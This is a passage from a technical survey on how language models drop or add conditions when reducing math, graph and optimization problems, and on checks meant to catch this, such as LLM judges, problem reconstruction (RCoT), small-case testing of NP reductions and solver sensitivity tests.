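| Maniparambil and colleagues | 455 puzzle attempts by one model | GPT-5 mini | Constraint forgetting | 4% |

### How reliable are the judges?

Guo and colleagues compared their judge's verdicts with those of human graders on 240 proofs. The Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.88. They found that the judge tended to be too strict when it disagreed with the graders. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 proved the test for divisibility by 11 using standard facts about remainders. The problem listed only the rules for adding and subtracting but didn't forbid others. The judge rejected the proof for using other rules, in effect adding a condition to the problem.

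The printed example of a transformation error is doubtful for the opposite reason. It concerns two points on the parabola y = x² + bx − 1/4, both to the left of its axis, with integer x-coordinates x₁ < x₂. DeepSeek-R1 correctly reduced the problem to showing that x₁ + x₂ < −b − 1. The explanation printed with the example gives x₁ = x₂ = 3 with −b = 6.4 as a counterexample to this step, but that drops the condition that x₁ < x₂. Since x₁ and x₂ are integers and x₁ is smaller, x₁ + x₂ + 1 is at most 2x₂, which is less than −b because the axis is at x = −b/2. The step is therefore true, although R1 justified it poorly.

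The number of failures also depends on which model judges the proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 32.5% of o3's proofs, DeepSeek-R1 accepted 46.5%, and ByteDance's Doubao 1.6 accepted 63.5%. The ranking of the ten models stayed much the same, but an audit based on Doubao's verdicts would have had just over half as many o3 failures to classify as one based on Gemini's.

For ComBench, reviewers checked 50 of the judge's scores. They accepted 45, called four debatable and rejected one. Four of the five disputed scores were among the 15 they checked for the three strongest models. The sample is small, but errors in good proofs may well be harder to judge.

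Kong and colleagues trained their verifier on about 2,000 expert annotations, and it accepts a proof only if eight separate passes all find it correct. On 94 proofs held back from training, it accepted 79.4% of the valid ones and rejected 85.0% of the invalid ones. If the same rates applied to GPT-5.5's attempts at the 245 problems, more than a third of the 94 attempts counted as failures would be valid proofs. The real proportion is probably lower, because the researchers chose test proofs that were hard to judge.

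A judge can also reach the correct verdict for the wrong reason, which matters more when identifying the causes of failures than when ranking models. Kong and colleagues tested this with 888 expert-annotated proofs. GPT-5.5 correctly rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but its score fell to 55.1 when its explanation also had to match the experts' account of the error. The human checks of RFMDataset and ComBench covered only verdicts and scores, so they provide little evidence about whether the judges put the failures in the right categories.

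## Can a missing condition be found by rereading or by rebuilding the problem?

The most direct way to catch a dropped condition is to reread the solution and look for what is missing. This is harder than looking for a wrong statement, because every statement in the solution may be correct. In the running example, a solver might write n = 6m, take the largest possible m, and answer 96. The arithmetic is correct, but the number 4 never appears in the solution.

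### How often readers notice an omission

In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025, later updated with newer models), Park, Deng and colleagues measured how often people and models notice such gaps. They took moral judgments about 400 scenes, each a picture with a short text, and had GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that reads images, explain the judgments step by step. To create an omission, they deleted a sentence that the verdict depended on and smoothed over the gap. In other explanations they planted a contradiction or an invented detail, and they left some unaltered.

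Each of 800 participants read one explanation and answered whether it contained a factual or logical error. Six models had a similar task.

| Planted error | Detected by people | Detected by models (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 39.4% | 30–68% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 70–94% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 50–88% |

People also reported an error in 15.5% of the unaltered explanations, so some of the 39.4% were probably lucky guesses. They reported errors more often when the verdict didn't match the benchmark's label. The share rose from 31% to 48% among those who read an explanation with an omission, and from 4% to 27% among those who read an unaltered one. Disagreement with the verdict therefore seems to have made people suspicious without helping them much to find the gap.

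Asking a model several times did not solve the problem. Park and colleagues ran the check five times on 50 explanations of each kind. The model found every contradiction in all five runs but missed 58% of the omissions every time.

The wording of the prompt mattered much more. Park and colleagues gave a judge model three different prompts. The generic one asked only whether the reasoning contained an error, the second defined the three types of error, and the third also told the judge to check for a missing premise.

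| Prompt | Omissions detected | Contradictions detected | Inventions detected | Unaltered explanations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 31% | 75% | 82% | 20% |
| List of error types | 79% | 98% | 99% | 20% |
| Aimed at omissions | 90% | 82% | 80% | 50% |

The list of error types clearly helped, raising detection by 48 points with no more false alarms. The third prompt is harder to recommend. Suppose 100 of 1,000 explanations contain an omission and the rest are sound. The list catches 79 omissions and raises 180 false alarms, while the third prompt catches 90 and raises 450. The third prompt therefore catches 11 more omissions but raises 270 more false alarms.

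These rates come from moral explanations, where a reader may accept a gap because the missing step seems too obvious to state. A mathematics problem lists its conditions, so a checker can compare the solution with them.

Models can miss deletions even when they have both texts. *AbsenceBench* (2025) put an original document next to a copy with parts deleted and asked models what was missing. The models did poorly, although simple heuristics solve the task. One explanation is that attention works on tokens, and a gap has none. Placeholders at the gaps recovered much of the lost performance, but a checker could insert them only if it already knew where the gaps were.

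*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes the same weakness in judges of AI-written clinical notes and a more practical remedy. The best prompt found by an automatic search made the judge go through a list of items, so it asked "Is this here?" about each one instead of "Is anything missing?". In the running example, a checker would ask in turn where the solution uses "at most 100", "divisible by 6", "not divisible by 4" and "largest".

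### Linking each step to its premises

One way to answer such questions is to record what each step depends on. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, have a model do this for finished solutions. For each step, the model names the step's premises, the smallest set of earlier steps that is enough to verify it. The model then checks the step against only those premises, so that the rest of the solution doesn't distract it. A program then follows the links between steps to find those that follow from their premises but have a wrong premise. Mukherjee and colleagues call these accumulation errors.

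The researchers tested the method on 607 solutions to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two other collections. OpenAI's o1-preview supplied the reference labels. The researchers checked 71 samples and disagreed with its error labels in 5 of them. With GPT-4o as the checker, the share of GSM8K steps labelled correctly rose from 68.5% with the full context to 79.8% with only the premises. Most of the improvement on wrong solutions came from accumulation errors, where GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 13% to 45%. For steps that were wrong in themselves, it rose only from 48% to 55%. The method also raised more false alarms in some cases, such as on correct MATH solutions, where GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.6% to 91.8%.

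The links reveal little about dropped conditions, because the method treats the whole problem statement as a single premise, step 0. A link to step 0 shows that a step uses something in the problem, but not which condition. If each condition had its own entry, the solution that ends in 96 would look like this:

| Step | Premises |
|---|---|
| 1. Write n = 6m | Divisible by 6 |
| 2. m is at most 16 | Step 1, at most 100 |
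| 3. The largest m is 16, so n = 96 | Steps 1 and 2, largest |

No step uses the condition "not divisible by 4", so a program could flag it as unused. The program would also flag it for a bound of 95, where the answer is correct even without the condition. Unlike a comparison of final answers, this check can therefore find a dropped condition that doesn't affect the answer.

An unused condition is only a reason to look more closely, because a correct solution can ignore a redundant one, such as a requirement that n be even.

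The links can also show that a solution uses every condition when one of its steps uses a condition wrongly. Suppose the solver applies "not divisible by 4" to m instead of n. With a bound of 100, the largest such m is 15, and the solver still gets the right answer, 90. With a bound of 89, the solver gets m = 14 and answers 84, which is wrong because 84 is divisible by 4. Only a check of the step itself can find this error.

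The method is better suited to detecting added assumptions. If a step assumes that m is prime and nothing in the problem or the earlier steps supports this, Mukherjee and colleagues count the assumption as a logical error.

Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues (2026), in *VeryTrace*, leave more of the checking to ordinary programs. They translate a solution into a structured form that records the dependencies between steps. Programs then check the calculations, dependencies and constraints, and a model judges only what the programs can't check. But the translation also restates the problem, and programs can't check a constraint it leaves out.

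Mukherjee and colleagues also found that models detect planted errors more easily than errors that arise in a model's own reasoning. Given the full context, GPT-4o correctly labelled 75% of steps in GSM8K solutions with a planted error, but only 54% in solutions that Llama-3.1-8B got wrong on its own. Park and colleagues also planted their omissions, so models may notice an even smaller share of the omissions that occur in ordinary reasoning.

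### Rebuilding the problem from the solution

Another approach is to hide the problem, ask a model to reconstruct it from the solution, and compare the reconstruction with the original. Xue, Wang and colleagues introduced this method, called Reversing Chain-of-Thought, in *RCoT* (2023). They tested it mainly on that year's ChatGPT, so their numbers are dated, but the procedure is still a clear example of how to look for a missing condition.

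In one of their examples, Mary has two potted plants on each of her 40 window ledges, received 18 more yesterday, and will give away one from each ledge. How many will she have left? ChatGPT calculated 80 − 40 = 40, overlooking the 18 new plants. The correct answer is 58. RCoT checks a solution like this in four steps:

1. **Rebuild.** The model reads only the solution and writes a problem to match it. For Mary, the rebuilt problem has the ledges and the plants she gives away but not the 18 new ones.
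2. **List.** The model lists the conditions of the original and rebuilt problems.
3. **Compare.** For each original condition, the model answers whether it follows from the rebuilt list. If not, the solution has dropped or changed it. For each rebuilt condition, the model answers whether it follows from the original list. If not, the solution has added it. The model also judges whether both problems ask the same question.
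4. **Revise.** The model receives a list of the mismatches and solves the problem again. If there are none, the original answer stands.

A single mistake can produce both a missing condition and a new one. In another example, Lana puts 72 nickels into stacks of 8, but ChatGPT divided by 5 and answered 14. The rebuilt problem has stacks of 5, so comparing it with the original shows that "8 in each stack" is missing and "piles of 5" is new. After this feedback, ChatGPT gave the correct answer, 9.

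Checking whether a condition follows from the other list, rather than whether it appears there, avoids some false alarms. For example, a rebuilt problem that leaves out a redundant condition would still pass.

*Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates* (2026) measures the two directions with recall and precision. One model explains a formal certificate in words, and another rebuilds the certificate from the explanation. Recall is the share of the original facts that appear in the rebuilt certificate, and precision is the share of the rebuilt facts that were in the original. The running example has three conditions: "at most 100", "divisible by 6" and "not divisible by 4". Dropping the last gives a recall of 2/3 and a precision of 1, while adding "m is prime" to all three gives a recall of 1 and a precision of 3/4. *SAC-Opt* (2025) uses a similar check for optimization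 models, rebuilding the constraints from the solver code.

### Why one overall comparison did harm

Xue and colleagues tested whether the lists are necessary by asking ChatGPT to compare the two problems as wholes. They also removed parts of the item-by-item comparison. AQuA contains multiple-choice algebra problems, and SVAMP contains short word problems.

| Method | GSM8K | AQuA | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
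| No check | 79.0 | 51.3 | 76.7 |
| Full RCoT | 82.0 | 55.5 | 79.6 |
| Without comparing the questions | 80.9 | 54.6 | 79.2 |
| Without comparing the conditions | 80.1 | 53.5 | 78.1 |
| One overall comparison | 74.2 | 49.6 | 76.1 |

Each result is an average over three samples of about 256 problems, so differences of about a point may be due to chance. But the overall comparison scored 4.8 points lower on GSM8K than using no check, and 7.8 points lower than the full method.

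Comparing a rebuilt problem with the original as a whole can miss an error. In one example, Rebecca has 9 eggs, 99 bananas and 27 marbles and wants to split the eggs into groups of 3, but the rebuilt problem put all the items into groups. ChatGPT found no difference when it compared the two problems overall. The item-by-item comparison showed that only the eggs should be grouped.

The overall comparison must also have raised false alarms that led ChatGPT to replace correct answers with wrong ones, because the score fell below 79.0. Missed errors can't explain that drop, since RCoT keeps the original answer when it finds no mismatch. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) calls this kind of procedure detect-then-retry, and distinguishes versions that always use the second answer from those that choose between the two. After a false alarm, RCoT always uses the second answer, even if the first was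 correct.

A vague request to try again can also lower a model's accuracy. When Xue and colleagues told ChatGPT to double-check every answer, its score on AQuA fell from 51.3 to 42.7.

Better detection would have helped RCoT more than better wording of the feedback. When the researchers read the solutions and wrote the feedback themselves, ChatGPT scored 94.6 on GSM8K. When they told it only that an answer was wrong, it still scored 86.3, higher than the 82.0 it reached with RCoT's detailed but less reliable feedback.

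RCoT also uses more tokens than solving a problem once, and it scored only one point higher than self-consistency when the two used similar numbers of tokens. Self-consistency, with a vote over 30 solutions, averaged 83.5% across seven datasets with about 5,600 tokens per problem. Three runs of RCoT, combined by the same kind of vote, averaged 84.5% with about 5,500.

### Which errors it found

To see what RCoT detects, Xue and colleagues sorted 100 wrong ChatGPT answers by hand and recorded whether the method had found the cause.

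| Cause of the wrong answer | Found | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked condition | 5 | 6 |
| Invented condition | 16 | 31 |
| Misread question | 5 | 8 |
| Other, such as calculation errors | 0 | 55 |

The six cases in the first row are too few to estimate a detection rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval for 5 out of 6 runs from about 36% to nearly 100%, and the interval for invented conditions runs from about 33% to 70%, so the audit doesn't show that RCoT is better at finding overlooked conditions than invented ones.

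The zero in the last row follows from RCoT's design, because a solution with only a calculation error still matches the original problem. RCoT found the cause of 26 of the 100 errors, or 26 of the 45 that involved a changed problem.

The audit included only wrong answers, so it didn't measure how often RCoT flags sound solutions. It also left out solutions that dropped a condition and still reached the right answer. RCoT could in principle flag those, because it compares problems rather than answers, but correcting them would not have raised any of the scores above.

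### When rebuilding fails

A solution can repeat a condition without using it. Suppose the solver begins, "We want the largest integer up to 100 that is divisible by 6 but not by 4", then forgets to exclude multiples of 4 and answers 96. The rebuilding model can copy that sentence, so the rebuilt problem matches the original and the error goes undetected. This matters more for reasoning models than for the ChatGPT of 2023, because reasoning models typically begin by restating the problem. Removing the restatement before rebuilding would help, though the solver may repeat the condition elsewhere.

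*Can Test-Time Reconstruction Close the Loop on Latent Reasoning?* (2026) applies rebuilding to latent reasoning, in which a model works with internal states instead of text, so there are no written steps to copy. The method tries to reconstruct the question from these states and uses the result to adjust a small set of temporary weights, so that the states keep more of the question's conditions. The paper describes this as a structural check "rather than a certificate of correctness". That caution is justified, because a model that stored the entire question but ignored half of it would pass the check. Li, Krishnan and Padman's work on hidden constraints suggests that a state can contain a condition that has little effect on the answer.

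A model that rebuilds a problem from its solution may fill gaps from memory. If a solution to a famous puzzle leaves out one of the usual rules, the model may recognize the puzzle and put the rule back, which hides the omission. If the puzzle is an altered version and the solution is correct, the model may write the usual version instead and raise a false alarm.

Rebuilding the problem should work better when the solver itself switched to the familiar problem. In the boat problem from RoR-Bench, o1 added the boat's own speed to the current, so a problem rebuilt from that solution would probably have the boat sailing downstream, while in the original it drifts. The method would then catch the error if the model comparing the two problems treated this as a real difference and not as a typo.

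A correct solution can also leave out an irrelevant condition. One of Xue and colleagues' examples describes a series with 11 books and 17 films, and asks how many more films than books you have consumed if you read 7 of the books and watched 21 of the films. The intended answer is 21 − 7 = 14. ChatGPT changed 21 to 17 because the series has only 17 films, and answered 10. RCoT detected a mismatch, but its feedback was to consider all the conditions, including the size of the series, and ChatGPT answered 10 again. It reached 14 only after a person explained that the size of the series didn't matter.

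To avoid this problem, RCoT instructs the model to leave out conditions unrelated to the calculation. But the model may misclassify a relevant condition as irrelevant and leave it off the list for the same reason it left it out of the solution.

Rebuilding the problem can also flag harmless losses, because a good reduction doesn't need to keep everything in the original. A model that sees only "Find 6 times the largest odd m up to 16" can't recover the original bound of 100, so a strict comparison would report the bound as lost. If the model sees the full solution, it can recover the bound from the line that derives m ≤ 16.

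### Working backwards from the question

A related method checks whether a problem contains enough information to solve it. In *Reverse Thinking Enhances Missing Information Detection in Large Language Models*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2025) have a model start from the question, list everything it would need to know, and mark each item as given, derivable or missing. In one example, John buys some apples and gives 3 to Mary, and the question is how many he had at first. The model needs the number he gave away and the number he has left. The second is missing, so the problem has no definite answer.

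Liu and colleagues tested this on 105 problems based on GSM8K and 101 based on MATH, after having people remove essential information from 52 of the first set and 39 of the second. On the MATH set, GPT-5 recognized 62% of the incomplete problems without the method and 77% with it, a difference of six problems. Its recognition of complete problems rose slightly, from 94% to 98%. GPT-3.5, a much older model, improved from 21% to 59% on the incomplete MATH problems but wrongly flagged more complete problems as incomplete. Liu and colleagues found that most false alarms concerned values the problem implied but didn't state.

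This test can be applied to a reduced problem, but it would miss most dropped conditions. It detects omissions that make a problem unsolvable, and dropping a condition more often leaves a solvable problem with a different answer. For example, "Find the largest integer up to 100 that is divisible by 6" can be solved even if the original problem had another condition. The test would catch the loss of "up to 100", because there is no largest multiple of 6.

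### Writing checks into the reasoning

The methods so far examine a finished solution or a problem statement. *Constraint-Anchored Reasoning Traces* (Cheng, Dai and Sun, July 2026) proposes checking the reasoning as the model writes it. The models in the paper answer questions about images, and they were trained to add short symbolic assertions between steps, such as count(red_objects) = 3. An object detector and a small neural network compare each assertion with the image, and a logic program checks that it doesn't contradict earlier ones. If an assertion fails, the system deletes everything after the last accepted assertion and the model tries again, up to three times.

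With LLaVA-NeXT-13B, an open model, a first error made every later step wrong in 65% of cases without the checks and 14% with them. On GQA, a set of questions about photographs, accuracy was 69.4% with the checks and 64.8% for a model that had the same training but no checks.

Nearly all of this gain depended on returning to an earlier point. When the system checked assertions but didn't go back, accuracy was 65.2%. False alarms lowered accuracy here too, to 67.8%, when a stricter threshold for accepting assertions made the system discard more correct steps.

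The system checks only what the model asserts. If the assertion language can't express anything in a step, the model writes an empty marker and continues. Increasing the number of predicates, such as "count" or "left of", from 7 to 14 raised accuracy on GQA from 66.9% to 69.4%, and increasing it to 18 added only 0.4 points. The assertions describe the image, so a model that misreads the question can make true assertions about the wrong objects.

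For the same reason, a solver that has forgotten "not divisible by 4" would not write an assertion about it. The assertions would have to come from the original problem, before the solver simplifies it. A program could then reject 96 immediately, but it could not reject an answer whose only fault is that it is too small, such as 78.

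## Can a reduction be checked by testing it on small cases?

Rereading a solution and rebuilding the problem both rely on a model to judge whether two texts mean the same thing. If the original and reduced problems are small enough to solve directly, a program can compare their answers instead. The answer-match filter in Markov Chain of Thought does this for one problem at a time. A program can test reductions between computational problems more thoroughly, because these reductions must preserve the answer for every input and the program can generate inputs freely.

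Many of these reductions connect NP-complete problems. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. A yes/no problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has a solution that can be checked in polynomial time. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every problem in NP reduces to it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for one NP-complete problem would therefore give one for all of them, but nobody has found such an algorithm or proved that none exists.

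### Independent sets and vertex covers

A graph consists of points, called vertices, and edges that each join two of them. An independent set is a set of vertices with no edge between any two. A vertex cover is a set of vertices that contains at least one end of every edge. Deciding whether a graph has an independent set of size k is NP-complete, and so is deciding whether it has a vertex cover of size k.

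A graph with n vertices has an independent set of size k exactly when it has a vertex cover of size n − k. If no edge has both ends in a set S of k vertices, then every edge has at least one end outside S, so the other n − k vertices form a cover. The same argument works in reverse. The reduction from independent set to vertex cover therefore keeps the graph and replaces k with n − k.

Suppose a model reduces independent set to vertex cover but leaves k unchanged instead of replacing it with n − k, where n is the number of vertices. Testing the reduction on a single edge with k = 1 can't reveal the fault, because n − k is also 1. On a triangle with k = 2, the reduction wrongly answers "yes", because any two vertices form a cover but no two are independent.

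A program can find such counterexamples by building every graph on n vertices, trying each k from 1 to n, and solving both problems by checking every set of vertices. Here the reduction already fails on a single edge with k = 2, so the program doesn't need the triangle. But the number of graphs grows very fast with n. There are 64 labeled graphs on four vertices, 32,768 on six and about 35 trillion on ten.

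### A fault that first appears at six vertices

DiCicco and colleagues built the Karp Dataset by writing detailed proofs of 90 reductions from textbooks and papers. They then asked three models to write their own reductions, with proofs. A graduate student in theoretical computer science scored each answer 0 (completely wrong), 1 (significant but fixable flaws) or 2 (correct or nearly so). The table shows the average scores on eight problems at undergraduate homework level and eight harder ones.

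| Model | Homework level | Harder |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1.5 | 0.875 |
| Llama 70B | 0.875 | 0.375 |
| Llama 70B, trained further on the dataset | 1.25 | 0.5 |

The models are from 2024, and one grader scored only 16 problems, so the averages are weak evidence about current systems. The individual answers are more informative. On the reduction from independent set to vertex cover, o1 and the original Llama both scored 2, while the further-trained Llama scored 1.

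One of o1's failures shows how hard a fault can be to notice. A clique is a set of vertices that are all adjacent to each other. A balanced biclique is two groups of equal size, with every vertex in one adjacent to every vertex in the other. A tempting way to reduce finding a clique to finding a balanced biclique is to make a left and a right copy of each vertex, and join the left copy of u to the right copy of v whenever u and v are adjacent or the same vertex. A clique of size k then gives a biclique with k vertices on each side.

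The converse fails because the two sides of a biclique can come from different vertices. Suppose a graph has six vertices in two groups of three, with every edge between the groups and none within them. Its largest clique has two vertices, but the left copies of one group and the right copies of the other form a biclique with three vertices on each side.

No graph with fewer than six vertices reveals this fault. If c vertices appear on both sides of a biclique, those vertices and one further vertex from each side form a clique of size c + 2. A counterexample has no clique of size k, so c ≤ k − 3, and the biclique has 2k − c ≥ k + 3 distinct vertices. Since c cannot be negative, k is at least 3, and the graph needs at least six vertices. The reduction therefore passes all 5,405 tests on graphs with up to five vertices. It fails ten of the 196,608 tests on graphs with six vertices, each on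 a relabelling of the graph above.

Random tests could easily miss it too. *Karp* (Zhang, Hartline and Dimoulas, 2022) introduced a language for writing reductions as programs, which can then run on randomly generated inputs. A tester that draws six-vertex graphs with equal probability will find a counterexample about once in 3,277 draws.

The answer o1 actually gave also had a more basic error. It never joined a vertex's left copy to its own right copy, so it fails on a single edge with k = 2, a failure that enumeration would have caught immediately.

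In another case, the grader gave o1 a score of 1 for a reduction from independent set to induced matching because its proof overlooked some of the possible matchings. The mapping itself preserves every answer, so it would pass any test on small cases, since such tests check the mapping and not the proof.

DiCicco and colleagues also found that models failed to judge whether reductions were correct. In conference slides from 2026, they still describe self-verification as weak. Their example is a plausible reduction that includes adding edges to avoid conflicts but doesn't specify which edges.

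### Checking every graph of one size

A solver can cover many more cases if the graph is treated as unknown. *A SAT-based Approach for Specification, Analysis, and Justification of Reductions* (Janičić, 2025) does this with a SAT solver, a program that looks for true/false values that satisfy a logical formula. The formula's variables represent the graph's possible edges and the members of a proposed solution. The formula describes a counterexample, which is a graph and a set of vertices that solves one problem while the corresponding set fails to solve the other.

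Janičić's first example reduces clique to vertex cover by swapping edges and non-edges and replacing k with n − k. For graphs with 50 vertices and k = 20, the solver showed in about two seconds that no counterexample exists. There are about 10³⁶⁹ such graphs, too many to check one by one.

As Janičić points out, even this is not a general proof, because it covers only the chosen size. For example, the faulty reduction from independent set to vertex cover leaves k unchanged when it should become n − k. With 50 vertices and k = 25, the two values are equal, so the reduction gives the right answer for every such graph.

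A search can also find no counterexample because the solver is broken. *Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics* (2026), an account of mathematical work with an AI system, warns that a solver that finds nothing because of a rounding error looks the same as one that finds nothing because no solution exists. A simple precaution is to run the tester on a reduction with a known fault and check that it finds a counterexample.

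Tests also can't catch a misreading of the original problem if whoever writes the test has misread it in the same way. In *Problem Reductions at Scale*, Pan, An and Liu (2026) used AI agents to write a library of 265 reductions among 190 types of problem. For each reduction, a test converts a small example, solves the reduced problem, translates the solution back and compares it with a direct solution of the original. But if the agent has misread the original problem, the direct solver may contain the same misreading, and the two answers will agree. Pan and colleagues therefore go through each finished reduction with the expert who proposed it, to catch misreadings that the automated tests miss.

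### Why no program can check every reduction

In *Specification and Automatic Verification of Computational Reductions*, Grange, Vehlken and colleagues (2024) study whether an algorithm can decide if a given mapping is a reduction from one problem to another. For arbitrary mappings the question is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case.

In the independent set example, suppose a mapping runs some program M for up to n steps, leaves k unchanged if M stops in that time, and otherwise replaces k with n − k. The mapping is fast to compute, and it is a correct reduction exactly when M never stops. An algorithm that could verify every reduction could therefore decide whether any given program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. If M stops after a million steps, the mapping passes every test on graphs with fewer than a million vertices.

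Checking a reduction is still difficult with a simple mapping if the problems can be complicated. Suppose the answer to the original problem is always "no". Then the mapping that leaves every input unchanged is a reduction exactly when the answer to the second problem is also always "no". Whether it is always "no" is undecidable if the second problem can be any property expressible in first-order logic, where "for all" and "there exists" range over individual vertices.

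Grange and colleagues avoid this by restricting the mappings and fixing the two problems in advance. Their cookbook reductions follow recipes such as "for every edge of the original graph, add a triangle to the new one". Correctness is decidable if the patterns a recipe matches have limited size and first-order logic can express the reduced problem. For recipes that only replace each edge with a fixed piece of graph, called a gadget, correctness is decidable even if the reduced problem is expressed in a richer logic that also allows statements about sets of vertices. That logic can express whether a graph can be coloured with three colours so that adjacent vertices differ.

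The proofs sort the recipes into finitely many types and show that recipes of the same type are either all correct or all wrong. An algorithm then only has to determine a recipe's type and look it up in a finite list. The proofs show that such a list exists but don't give a method for computing it for every pair of problems.

For some pairs of problems, Grange and colleagues give an explicit test. One reduction goes from vertex cover to feedback vertex set, which asks for k vertices whose removal leaves a graph without cycles. The reduction replaces each edge with a gadget, and it works exactly when the gadget contains a cycle and removing either of its two attachment points destroys all its cycles. A triangle passes this test, but leaving the edge unchanged fails because a single edge has no cycle. This one small check is enough for every graph because a proof connects the gadget to the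 whole reduction.

*Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures* (2025) uses the same principle at a larger scale. AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's coding agent, searched for gadgets used to prove that certain problems are hard even to approximate. Checking its 19-variable gadget meant going through on the order of 4¹⁹, or 275 billion, constraints. AlphaEvolve also wrote a checker about 10,000 times faster, which the search used. The researchers verified the final gadgets with the slow exhaustive method, so the theorems don't depend on the faster checker.

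### How much one condition can change

Some NP-complete problems become easy if a single condition changes. Colouring a graph with three colours is NP-complete, for example, but with two colours a program can alternate them from vertex to vertex until it either succeeds or finds a contradiction.

One warning sign requires no test cases. If a model reduces an NP-complete problem to one with a known fast algorithm, and the reduction is also fast, the reduction has almost certainly lost information. Otherwise the model would have found a fast algorithm for every problem in NP.

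Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues introduced P2NPCBench, a benchmark with 12 such pairs, in *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (October 2026). They tested 12 models on 2,114 problem statements. The models had to write programs that solve the problems directly, not reductions, and a program counted as correct only if it passed every test. The table shows average accuracy for four of the pairs and for all 12.

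| NP-complete version | Easy version | NP-complete | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour a graph with three colours | Two colours | 40.0% | 74.7% |
| Find a clique or independent set in any graph | The vertices are intervals, adjacent if they overlap | 51.3% | 84.3% |
| Schedule jobs that each have their own order of machines | Two machines, always in the same order | 28.6% | 73.6% |
| Send several goods through a network in whole units | One kind of goods | 33.7% | 54.3% |
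| All 12 pairs | | 35.4% | 63.8% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model tested, scored 68.4% on the NP-complete versions and 94.4% on the easy ones.

A model that understands the three-colour problem perfectly could still fail to solve it on large graphs, so the gap doesn't show that models overlooked the condition that makes the problem hard.

Rewording gives more direct evidence about reading, because it leaves the correct answers unchanged. A model repeatedly rewrote the statements to hide the familiar textbook phrasing, stopping when a panel of other models failed or it reached a limit. This lowered accuracy from 61.4% to 41.9% on the NP-complete versions and from 86.0% to 56.4% on the easy ones. As with trap problems, these drops don't show how often models misread ordinary problems.

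Automated checks can also miss unfaithful rewrites. Each rewritten statement had to pass several checks, including tests with a reference program, a solution by an outside model and a comparison with the original by another model. People reviewed 480 of the statements that passed and judged 20 (4.2%) unfaithful to the original. Sayeedi and colleagues removed those 20, but if the rate was the same among the unreviewed statements, about 70 more remain.

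### Errors of reduction and errors of solving

A program can fail because it solves a changed problem or solves the original one badly. Sayeedi and colleagues print ten failed programs, and these five illustrate the difference.

| Task | What the program did | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Send three kinds of goods through a network in whole units | Didn't require goods entering a junction to leave it, and allowed fractions | Dropped conditions |
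| Run one job's ten steps in order | Ignored the order, answering 5 instead of 10 | Dropped condition |
| Fit six tasks into five time slots at three stations | Gave every task its own slot | Added assumption |
| Arrange 50 items in a line | Used a correct method that needed a table with 2⁵⁰ entries | Solving |
| Cover 165 elements exactly once with sets of three | Used a correct search that ran out of time | Solving |

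The benchmark's totals don't separate the two kinds. On the NP-complete versions, 44.1% of failed test cases were crashes, 33.2% were wrong answers and 22.7% ran out of time. Some wrong answers came from misread conditions, such as taking "exactly one" to mean "at least one", and others came from errors in methods or output. Crashes can also hide a changed problem. The network program crashed because a software package was missing, and the time-slot program crashed on an indexing error.

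Sayeedi and colleagues found that a time limit ten times as long raised accuracy on the NP-complete versions by only 3.4 points, and they conclude that most failures come from incorrect or broken programs. The number of timeouts is better evidence for this than the small gain, because even a correct search would handle only about three more vertices in ten times the time if its running time doubled with each additional vertex.

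Two of the printed programs, both by Mistral Medium 3.5, show that a small case can expose one faulty reduction and miss another. The program that ignored the order of steps adds up the work on each machine and reports the largest total. The other schedules jobs strictly in input order, which excludes better schedules. When given two jobs that use two machines in opposite orders, with each step taking 10 units of time, it answered 40 instead of 20. The first program would pass that test, since each machine has 20 units of work. The second would pass the ten-step test that the first one failed, because that test has only one job and so no order of jobs to choose.

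## How are optimization models checked for missing constraints?

The programs in P2NPCBench had to solve each scheduling or network problem themselves. A language model can also leave that work to an optimization solver, a program that finds the best values for unknowns. The language model then only has to translate the problem into an optimization model, or formulation. A formulation has variables for the quantities to choose, an objective to maximize or minimize, and constraints the values must satisfy.

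*Opt-Verifier* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from NL4Opt, a benchmark of 289 elementary word problems. A fishery can move its catch by sled dog (100 fish and $50 per trip) or by truck (300 fish and $100 per trip). It can spend at most $1,000, and it must make fewer sled-dog trips than truck trips. If d is the number of sled-dog trips and t the number of truck trips, the formulation is to maximize 100d + 300t subject to 50d + 100t ≤ 1,000 and d < t, where d and t are non-negative whole numbers. The best plan is ten truck trips, which carry 3,000 fish.

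Trucks carry more fish per dollar, so the constraint d < t is slack here, and a formulation that omits it still runs and returns the right answer. The solver can report an undefined variable or contradictory constraints, but it can't report a missing constraint because it never receives the original text.

Liu and colleagues' published formulation of this problem has d ≤ t instead of d < t, because their prompt tells the model to write non-strict inequalities even for strict constraints. With a budget of $150, the original rule would allow only one truck trip, carrying 300 fish, while the weaker rule would also allow a sled-dog trip, for a total of 400.

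### A missing limit

Suppose the problem is to maximize 3x + 2y, where x + y is at most 4, x is at most 3, and neither variable is negative. The best solution is x = 3 and y = 1, which gives 11. If a model leaves out the limit of 3 on x, the solver returns x = 4 and y = 0, which gives 12.

A user with a new problem doesn't know that the answer should be 11, but can change a number in the problem, solve it again and see whether the optimum changes as it should.

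| Limit on x | Optimum, correct formulation | Optimum, limit missing |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11 | 12 |
| 2 | 10 | 12 |
| 0 | 8 | 12 |

Tightening a limit can only remove options, so the optimum must not rise. The faulty formulation passes this test because its optimum stays at 12. Requiring the optimum to fall would be too strict, since tightening a slack constraint may not change the optimum.

Setting the limit to 0 exposes the error. Now x has to be 0, so the optimum must be the same as when the user fixes x at 0 directly. In the faulty formulation, fixing x at 0 gives 8, but changing the limit to 0 still gives 12. The user can make this comparison without a correct formulation, but has to know that the number 3 in the text is a limit on x.

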